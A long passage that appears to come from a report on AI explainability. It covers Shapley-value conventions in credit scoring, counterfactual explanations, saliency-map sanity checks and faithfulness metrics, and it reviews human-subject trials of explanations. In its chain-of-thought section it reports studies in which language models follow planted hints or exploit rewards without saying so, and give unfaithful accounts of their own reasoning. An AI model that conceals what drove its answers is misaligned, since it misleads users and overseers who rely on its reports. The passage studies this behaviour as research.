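Lundberg and Lee show that, for a given v, only this rule has three attractive properties: the values add up to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes to rely on it more. More than one answer is still possible because v itself depends on a choice. A credit model can't score a form with the income box empty, so someone has to decide what to put there when income isn't yet "known".

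A made-up credit model shows how much depends on that. It gives 20 points for a short credit history and 70 for a long one, and never uses income. The past applicants divide as follows:

| | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 40% | 10% |
| High income | 10% | 40% |

Half of them have a short history, so the mean score is 45. An applicant with a low income and a short history scores 20, and the explanation has to account for the 25-point difference from the mean.

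One convention fills in missing features independently, as if income and history were unrelated. The other fills them in from applicants who share the known features. Among low-income applicants, 80% have a short history, so under the second convention, if only her low income is known, her expected score is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30.

| | Filled in independently | Filled in from correlated data |
|---|---|---|
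| Expected score, nothing known | 45 | 45 |
| Expected score, income known | 45 | 30 |
| Expected score, history known | 20 | 20 |
| Expected score, both known | 20 | 20 |
| Shapley value of income | 0 | −7.5 |
| Shapley value of history | −25 | −17.5 |

In the right-hand column, income changes the expected score by −15 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, which averages −7.5. History changes it by −25 if it comes first and by −10 if it comes second, which averages −17.5. Both columns add up to −25. The model and the applicant are the same in both, so whether part of that change is attributed to income, which the model never uses, depends only on the convention.

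This also happens with real data. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on ten measurements of diabetes patients. The model used only three of them, but filling in missing features from the training data gave the other seven non-zero Shapley values too. The paper also shows that if nobody else in the data shares any of a person's exact values, whichever feature is added first identifies her completely, so every feature gets the same Shapley value. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the results then depend on how close the values must be.

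Filling in features independently has a different problem: it can mislead when features depend heavily on one another, because it runs the model on implausible combinations, according to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for both conventions. For example, a credit model might have to score a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The name SHAP doesn't show which convention a vendor uses, because Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in a way that accounts for correlations between features, then suggest assuming independence to simplify the calculation.

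Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice of convention should depend on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under both conventions. When they reset up to ten features to the average, in rank order, the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the independent convention. That convention is therefore better for an applicant who wants to know what to change, although the experiment overstated what she could change, since the features included age.

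The correlated version's −7.5 reflects a gap in the example, where low-income applicants score 30 on average and high-income applicants 60. A regulator could reasonably use this number to check whether credit history is standing in for income. Chen and colleagues mention this use, and add that simpler checks of correlation can also find such stand-ins. But a refusal letter that blamed her income would still be wrong about how the model works. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can give zero to a relevant feature while crediting an irrelevant one.

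Lenders may use another convention for the reasons they give refused applicants. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes one that replaces the missing features with those of a reference applicant who passed. If that applicant had a high income and a long history, the values in the example would be −50 for history and 0 for income. Averaging probabilities instead of their log odds generally also changes the values. Two lenders with identical models could therefore honestly send the same person different reasons, and she couldn't tell why unless the lenders named the convention in their letters.

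### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual as a set of changed values that would have produced a different score from the model if everything else had stayed the same. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refused her on an income of £30,000 and would have approved her on £45,000. They proposed these explanations, which don't score individual features, partly because local models like LIME's can rate the importance of a feature very differently from one neighbourhood to the next, even when there is only one feature.

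To find one, a computer keeps the trained model fixed and searches for an altered application x′ that minimizes

λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′).

x is the real application, y′ is the score she needs and d measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The computer raises λ until the altered application's score is close enough to y′. Repeating the search from different random starting points can yield several counterfactuals.

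The choice of distance does a lot of the work. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. With an ordinary squared distance, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. They got sensible answers by dividing each change by the feature's typical spread:

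d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median distance of feature k from its own median. This distance also tends to leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short.

One Black student's counterfactual was, in effect, that the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. This is direct evidence that the prediction depended on race. None of the white students' counterfactuals involved a change of race, although the same network produced their predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged doesn't show that the attribute was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistics to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

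Even a counterfactual that the lender has checked by rerunning the model can be unhelpful, because there are usually many true ones. Suppose the bureau has put another woman's default on the applicant's file. "Without the default, you would have been approved" would lead her to the error. "With £4,000 more income, you would have been approved" may also be true, but it would not reveal the default. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Their method changes each field as if it were independent of the others. This is unrealistic for someone planning a career move, but it suits errors in a file, because a mistake in one field usually doesn't affect the others.

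Many counterfactual explanations can be true of the same decision, and different search methods often pick different ones. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compared 92,000 explanations and found the level of disagreement alarming. A dishonest deployer can make such explanations look innocent. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports the same weakness in LIME and SHAP.

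### Testing explanations against the model

A counterfactual can be tested by running the model on the changed input, but feature scores and highlighted images have no such built-in test. An explanation can look convincing and have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with maps that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove the output. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

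A map of what a network has learned ought to change in both tests. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed as the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes and needs no training. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, but the bird in the picture was still visible after several layers had been randomized, so someone judging by eye would have missed the problem.

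These checks became a standard reference, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their results depend on the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing isn't strong evidence either, since it shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

Another approach is to apply several explanation methods to the same decision and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues did this with six methods and four datasets. Two of the datasets, COMPAS (seven features for each defendant) and German Credit (twenty for each loan applicant), are close to the decisions that worry people. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally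 worse on German Credit. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top words in the same position. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.

Methods can disagree without any of them being broken. Plain gradients describe small changes near the case, while SHAP describes the distance from an average, so both may be correct about different things. Two methods that agree can also both be wrong, because they can share the same flaw. Disagreement still matters in practice, since 21 of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed said they had often run into it.

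One interviewee had seen a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. The interviewee would trust the prediction if the first explanation was right, but not if the second was. That seems a reasonable way to judge a prediction, but not to choose between explanations. A person who always keeps the explanation that makes sense will reject those that reveal a model doing something senseless, like the newsgroup model that relied on headers.

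### Why the benchmarks don't settle it

Researchers can test explanations against a known right answer if they build the model by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a collection of small hand-built models whose correct attributions can be calculated exactly. Most methods measure effects relative to a baseline case, so the benchmark's correct answers are also defined relative to a baseline. This is a good way to catch calculation errors in a method, but it can't show whether the baseline was the right one for a refused applicant.

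For models that were not built by hand, the usual test is to delete the features an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Deleting a feature means replacing it with something else, which raises the same problem as the empty income box. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on the replacement used.

Even when testers agree on what should replace a removed feature, reasonable tests can contradict each other. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the output drops when the features named by an explanation are removed, and a bigger drop is better. *Sufficiency* measures how much it drops when only those features are kept, and a smaller drop is better. Suppose a lender's risk score adds 60 points if there is any default on file, however many there are, and 30 points for a short history. An applicant with two defaults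 and a short history scores 90. One explanation names her first default and another names her short history. Comprehensiveness favors the short history, because removing it lowers the score by 30 points, while removing the first default changes nothing. Sufficiency favors the first default, because keeping only that feature lowers the score by 30 points, compared with 60 for keeping only the short history.

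| | Score with only this feature | Score without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| First default | 60 | 90 |
| Short history | 30 | 60 |

The first default ranks higher on sufficiency because it preserves more of the score on its own, but the short history ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing the first default changes nothing while the second default is still on file. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies such reversals as a practical problem for developers and auditors.

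Some tests are also too easy for certain methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that checking whether the scores add up to the right total will always favour methods designed to produce that total. Both sets of Shapley values in the income example would pass that check, including the set that attributes part of the result to an unused feature. A vendor that advertises a "faithfulness score" should therefore have to name the test and the replacement values, because the score means very little without them.

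### Reasoning in the model's own words

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, reads like an explanation and needs no separate explanation method. It explains the answer only if it mentions what actually influenced the answer, and researchers mostly test that by planting a hint in the prompt.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, notes the model's answer, and then asks the question again after a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by a different option. Only cases where the model switches to the suggested option count. If the written reasoning for the new answer never mentions the professor, the researcher marks that reasoning unfaithful.

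In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used planted cues of this kind and found that models often followed them but gave other reasons for their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) takes as its starting point a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which tested six kinds of hint. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate faithfulness. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

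Those two models date from early 2025. Young repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and added eleven other models or newer versions, all with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six different hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

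A less prominent result may matter more for deployed products. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. A product that shows customers only the answer would leave out most of these acknowledgements.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young then tested how much the rates depend on the marker. Three automatic markers judged the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The first looked for set phrases. The second did the same, but sent cases without such a phrase to a panel of three AI judges. The third was a stricter AI judge that checked whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

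| Share marked faithful | Set phrases | Phrases plus panel | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Hints that appeal to someone's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve with the panel and seventh with the stricter judge. The two disagree mostly about reasoning that mentions the hint in passing and then argues for the answer on other grounds. If an applicant's postcode had decided her case, a letter that mentioned the postcode but gave her income as the reason would have the same fault, so the stricter standard is the one that matters to her. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that nobody can observe the true reason directly, so every test has to use a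 stand-in for it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a serious objection to the hint test, which is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A professor's suggestion might lead a model to examine option C more closely and find a real argument for it. The written argument could then be an accurate, if incomplete, account of how the model reached its answer. The omission may not matter to a student who wants to know why C is right, but it does matter to an auditor looking for undue influence.

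Tests with planted hints are also limited because researchers know what to look for. In real use, nobody has a list of the factors that might be swaying a decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tries to find such factors without a list. In one task, close to the refused applicant's case, a language model plays a loan officer and decides on 2,500 synthetic applications. The procedure proposes factors that might matter, varies them, and keeps those that significantly shift decisions but are mostly missing from the model's written reasoning. It found such factors in a parallel hiring task. Because the applications are synthetic and the loan officer is a role set by a prompt, the test can show that a model is capable of unmentioned bias, but not how often any lender's system shows it.

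Written reasoning can also openly give a model's reason and still mislead someone who sees only part of the record. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models told to stick to a source text. In 65.1% of cases, a Claude Sonnet model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o typically failed by discussing the document's structure and departing from the text without saying so. Claude's reasoning gives the reason for the departure, but it looks responsible to anyone who hasn't seen the original instruction. To check such a system later, a deployer has to keep the instructions along with the reasoning.

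A deployer also cannot assume that an accurate system gives accurate explanations. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the faithfulness of a model's reasoning and the correctness of its answer. Unfaithfulness did rise with the model's uncertainty about its answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. If the same held for credit decisions, borderline applicants, for whom a small correction could change the outcome, would get the least reliable reasons.

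### Looking inside

If a model's account of itself is unreliable, researchers can try to trace the calculation directly. Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, are the best-known attempt. The researchers train a substitute for parts of the network. It breaks the network's activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognizable idea such as "Texas". For one prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer, then remove the weak links. The remaining links form a diagram of possible steps from prompt to answer, which the researchers test by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

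*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, applies these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Texas" as an intermediate step before "Austin", and swapping in features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. But when it was asked how it had done this, its output described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This is a clear case of an unfaithful explanation, and it was found without using a hint.

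The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute doesn't capture all of the network's activity, and the graphs don't explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. A method that works on a quarter of prompts is valuable for research, but a lender couldn't promise every refused applicant an explanation based on it.

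Simpler tools can sometimes detect an influence without explaining it. In work described in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a planted hint. They did this as well as an AI monitor that read all the reasoning afterwards. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) turn the activity at each layer into words to locate where the written reasoning starts to differ from the model's computation.

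Older attribution methods are not much more reliable when applied to a model's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of artificially changing those features. The scores were a modest guide to which features mattered, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28. They did not usefully predict the direction of a feature's effect, with a correlation of about −0.05 in the simpler of two set-ups and no significant correlation in the other. This is consistent with the impossibility results for feature attribution, which also concern direction.

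*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests proposed explanations of a model's behaviour on ordinary requests from real users. It changes the factor identified in the explanation and runs the model again to see whether the behaviour changes. It also tests whether interpretability tools help predict which explanations will pass. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the tools did not improve on predictions made from reading the conversation. With the conversation alone, predictions scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.87 when the model also wrote out its reasoning. Better tools or larger models might give a different result. In one example, the model's knowledge of a real person named Wilson overrode the user's explicit request, but its written reasoning gave no sign of this.

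Rerunning a case with one thing changed doesn't require access to a model's internals, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders. A lender that uses a language model to assess applications could remove the detail cited as the reason for a refusal and see whether the application is still refused. It would have to send the altered application through its whole system, because the software around a model can add instructions, fetch documents, apply a cut-off or rewrite the reasons before anyone reads them. The laboratory tests mostly leave those steps out, so a good result for a model may not hold for the letter an applicant receives.

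## Studies of people who receive explanations or data records

People can read a faithful explanation and still decide badly, so researchers also measure what people do with explanations. The participants in the experiments described here are all in the position of a loan officer, who sees a system's recommendation and makes the final decision, rather than that of the refused applicant.

An explanation can make the officer feel better informed, make her follow the system more often, or help her follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Only the last improves her decisions. Suppose she reviews 100 old applications whose outcomes the bank knows, and the system gives the right advice on 80.

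| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Follows wrong advice | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Follows the system overall | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Makes the right decision | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Explanations can make a person rely on a system more without improving her decisions overall. If she follows six more pieces of correct advice but also six more pieces of wrong advice, which is called over-reliance, she makes no more good decisions than before. She may well still say in a survey that the explanations helped. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how researchers measure these outcomes, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues that they should measure how well people recover from the system's errors, as well as their confidence and trust.

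### Showing people how the model works

Rudin argues for interpretable models partly because people can see what such a model leaves out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people in practice. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model used either two or eight facts about an apartment and added up an amount for each, such as $350,000 per bathroom. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

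The first experiment had about 250 people in each group. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. Compared with people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model, they also said they were more confident in their model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they followed its predictions no more closely, although it was more accurate than they were.

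The researchers then tested whether people would notice a serious mistake. The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the model's workings gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't, even though their screens showed the reason for the mistake next to the number of bathrooms. Going by the reported test statistics, the difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, and about a third in a second experiment that repeated the task with 750 new people and lower prices. For a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people without any model gave better estimates than people with a model, and those who saw the workings did worst.

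Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the unusual apartments. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. A loan officer might similarly get more from a warning that two entries in a file conflict than from seeing the whole points system. The participants were amateurs, and in at least the first three experiments they earned a flat fee regardless of their answers, so professionals with something at stake might look more carefully.

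### Advice with and without explanations

Many early studies reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their score, whether or not they understand it.

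Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test, and ended up with about 100 in each group. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a written argument for the test questions. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy.

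On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words supporting that answer were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when a human expert had prepared them.

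As with the loan officer, this flat average combined two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answers tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes unaided.

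On the law questions, 63% of the people who saw one kind of expert explanation said the AI had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. But the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

Jabbour and colleagues tested AI explanations with clinicians in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians in 13 US states read nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause in each case was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

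According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the trial, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they saw ordinary predictions with explanations. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't reverse the drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so the problem wasn't that they were unfaithful to the model. Clinicians mostly didn't act on this evidence that something was wrong. The trial may overstate the harm, because clinicians treating real patients could have ordered another test, but the result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that explanations will make human oversight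 work.

### Newer trials and meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports them as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations, where about 0.5 counts as a medium effect. People with an AI's help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether people saw explanations made no significant difference to either result. An earlier and smaller meta-analysis, summarized in *Explain To Decide* (2023), also found no significant gain from adding explanations to an AI's output.

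The same team's newest analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Unlike in the team's earlier analysis, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

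That is a real change from the older result, but it's weak evidence that explanations help people judge advice. The analysis compares experiments that also differed in their tasks and systems, and the team calls it exploratory. The team reports the link only for gains over people working alone, and people can make such gains just by following a better adviser more often, as in the hotel review study. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

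Another possibility is that the older experiments gave people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. They then compared people who had the AI's help with the better of the two alone:

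| | *g* | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

People plausibly need to see when an AI is wrong before they can learn which explanations to distrust. But the second interval includes zero, and none of the studies varied the feedback itself, so something else about those experiments might explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues told participants whether each answer was right, and their explanations still didn't help. Lenders also couldn't easily give their staff such feedback, since loans take years to repay and refused applicants have no loan to repay.

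Explanations from language models are in some ways a new case because they read like a colleague's reasoning, which could make people less likely to check them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them closely. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

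Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). The ranked list gave no significant benefit over working alone. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was right. They adopted wrong diagnoses in 25% to 31% of cases with the single diagnosis and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning thus seems to have improved accuracy without making radiologists more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, while the list, which resembles ordinary medical practice, seems to have made them more likely to accept one without significantly improving accuracy.

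Some of the gain probably came from more accurate answers rather than from the explanations themselves. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured it. The restricted comparison excludes many of the cases where AI support mattered most, so neither analysis settles whether the reasoning itself helped.

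Other recent results are mixed too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies of explanations and performance, of which five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In one experiment that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as relatively reliable, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a map of the important pixels raised it to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further gain. Outside medicine, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a randomized experiment in which explanations based on features, examples or both showed no benefit to any form of reliance. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) does report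 a benefit.

Self-reports are often more favourable. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, all three types of explanation tested raised clinicians' trust in the model and their sense of understanding it. Higher trust is not always desirable. The review of 13 studies also describes cases where explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust, as a hospital should want.

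The older findings mostly hold, although explanations can help in some settings. A vendor that says its explanations improve customers' decisions should have to show how those decisions compare with ones made from the same advice without explanations, and report separately the results when the advice was wrong.

### What engineers do with data records

Experiments on data documentation are much rarer in this literature, and the best-described one is small. Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), partly to help engineers avoid unwanted bias and choose suitable data. Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020) tested whether engineers with a datasheet would notice ethical problems in an unfamiliar dataset.

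Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers and students to plan a face recognition system that would recognize repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour in a chain of jewellery stores. All received a problem statement and 171 sample photos, which Boyd had selected so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It stated that the data reflected the mostly white and male users of the website they came from, and that the people pictured hadn't necessarily consented. Participants spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud while they worked.

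Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in five. The details are more persuasive than the totals. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet without encouragement, and four raised their first problem while reading it. One noticed the question of consent when the datasheet mentioned it, and the photos alone could hardly have revealed that issue. All four people who suggested finding a different dataset had a datasheet.

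Interviews also got people to notice problems, with less effort than a datasheet. When interviewed afterwards, everyone without a datasheet named at least one ethical problem, in some cases only when Boyd asked directly. They evidently knew about such problems but hadn't thought to mention them, or hadn't thought them relevant. Noticing a problem didn't guarantee a sensible remedy. One engineer without a datasheet planned to darken the skin in existing photos. Another, who had a datasheet, considered doing the same but rejected the idea because facial features differ too.

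Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were already on people's minds. The datasheet was also unusually frank. The experiment is therefore some evidence that engineers will read and use an honest record, but little evidence of what they would do with a vague or promotional one.

Employers influence whether engineers write honest records or act on them. For the Mozilla report *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 people who build AI systems and interviewed seven more. The survey went to people who already worked on transparency, so they were probably more committed to it than most builders. Only 19 respondents answered all 48 questions.

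The 52 survey respondents worked on transparency mainly to debug their models and make them more accurate. They ranked legal compliance and audits last among 12 possible motives. Of the 52, 21 could advise on AI decisions but not veto them, and one interviewee's managers would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. The survey predates the EU's AI Act, which may have changed the ranking.

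Of the 19 people who answered a question about explanation tools, 12 distrusted the results and seven were sceptical or unsure. By contrast, 19 of the 22 who answered a question about data said they knew the provenance of their training and testing data, though this figure is self-reported. Some also used public datasets, described in one answer as "whatever is available".

Interviewees also said that experts in other fields often don't admit when they can't understand an explanation, so the builders never hear about it. If doctors or loan officers do the same in user surveys, they will overstate how informed they feel.

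### Explanations for auditors and applicants

Explanations that don't improve a user's decisions may still help an auditor or developer, who can review hundreds of cases without having to decide any of them and can have the model changed when something looks wrong. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial saw one patient at a time and couldn't change the model.

Explanations have revealed that some models rely on unreliable signals. LIME showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, where closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The correlation was real, but a hospital that relied on it could misjudge patients once the pattern of visits changed. A clinician who was shown that the model used these visits would recognize the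 problem immediately.

Such cases show that inspection can find faults, but not how many it misses or whether ordinary testing would have found the same ones. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* distinguishes using explanations for debugging from using them to advise clinicians. It also cites work in which explanations were ineffective at finding misleading correlations. The builders in Mozilla's survey seem to have recognized both this use and its limits, since they mostly wanted transparency for debugging but didn't trust the tools.

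Unlike the online participants and doctors, the refused applicant doesn't have to judge the model's reasoning, because she can recognize a default that isn't hers. The disappointing results with those groups therefore don't count against giving her a reason, but they don't support it either, since none of the experiments asked people to challenge a decision about themselves.

In a direct test, researchers would give volunteers mock credit files, some with another person's default in them, and send them different refusal letters. One letter would contain only the refusal, another would add the main reason, and a third would also name the bureau that supplied the entry. The researchers could then count how many people found the error and got it corrected, and how many with accurate files wasted time on an appeal.

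## Experiments that trace a model back to its training data

The explanations in those studies concerned a system's outputs. Data owners want to trace a model back to its training data instead. The novelist who couldn't tell from a California disclosure whether a developer had used her book can try to find out from the model itself.

A novelist may want to know whether her novel was in the training data, or whether it contributed to a particular output, such as a story that sounds like hers. These questions need different methods, because a developer may have trained the model on her novel without the novel noticeably affecting that story.

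### How a membership test works

A membership test estimates whether a given document was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried this on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, and treated it as a privacy problem. If a model was trained on hospital records, learning that someone is in them is enough to reveal something about that person.

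A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training raises the probabilities of the text it uses, so a document that the model predicts unusually well may have been in the training data. The basic score is the average log-probability of the document's T tokens:

L(d) = (1/T) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

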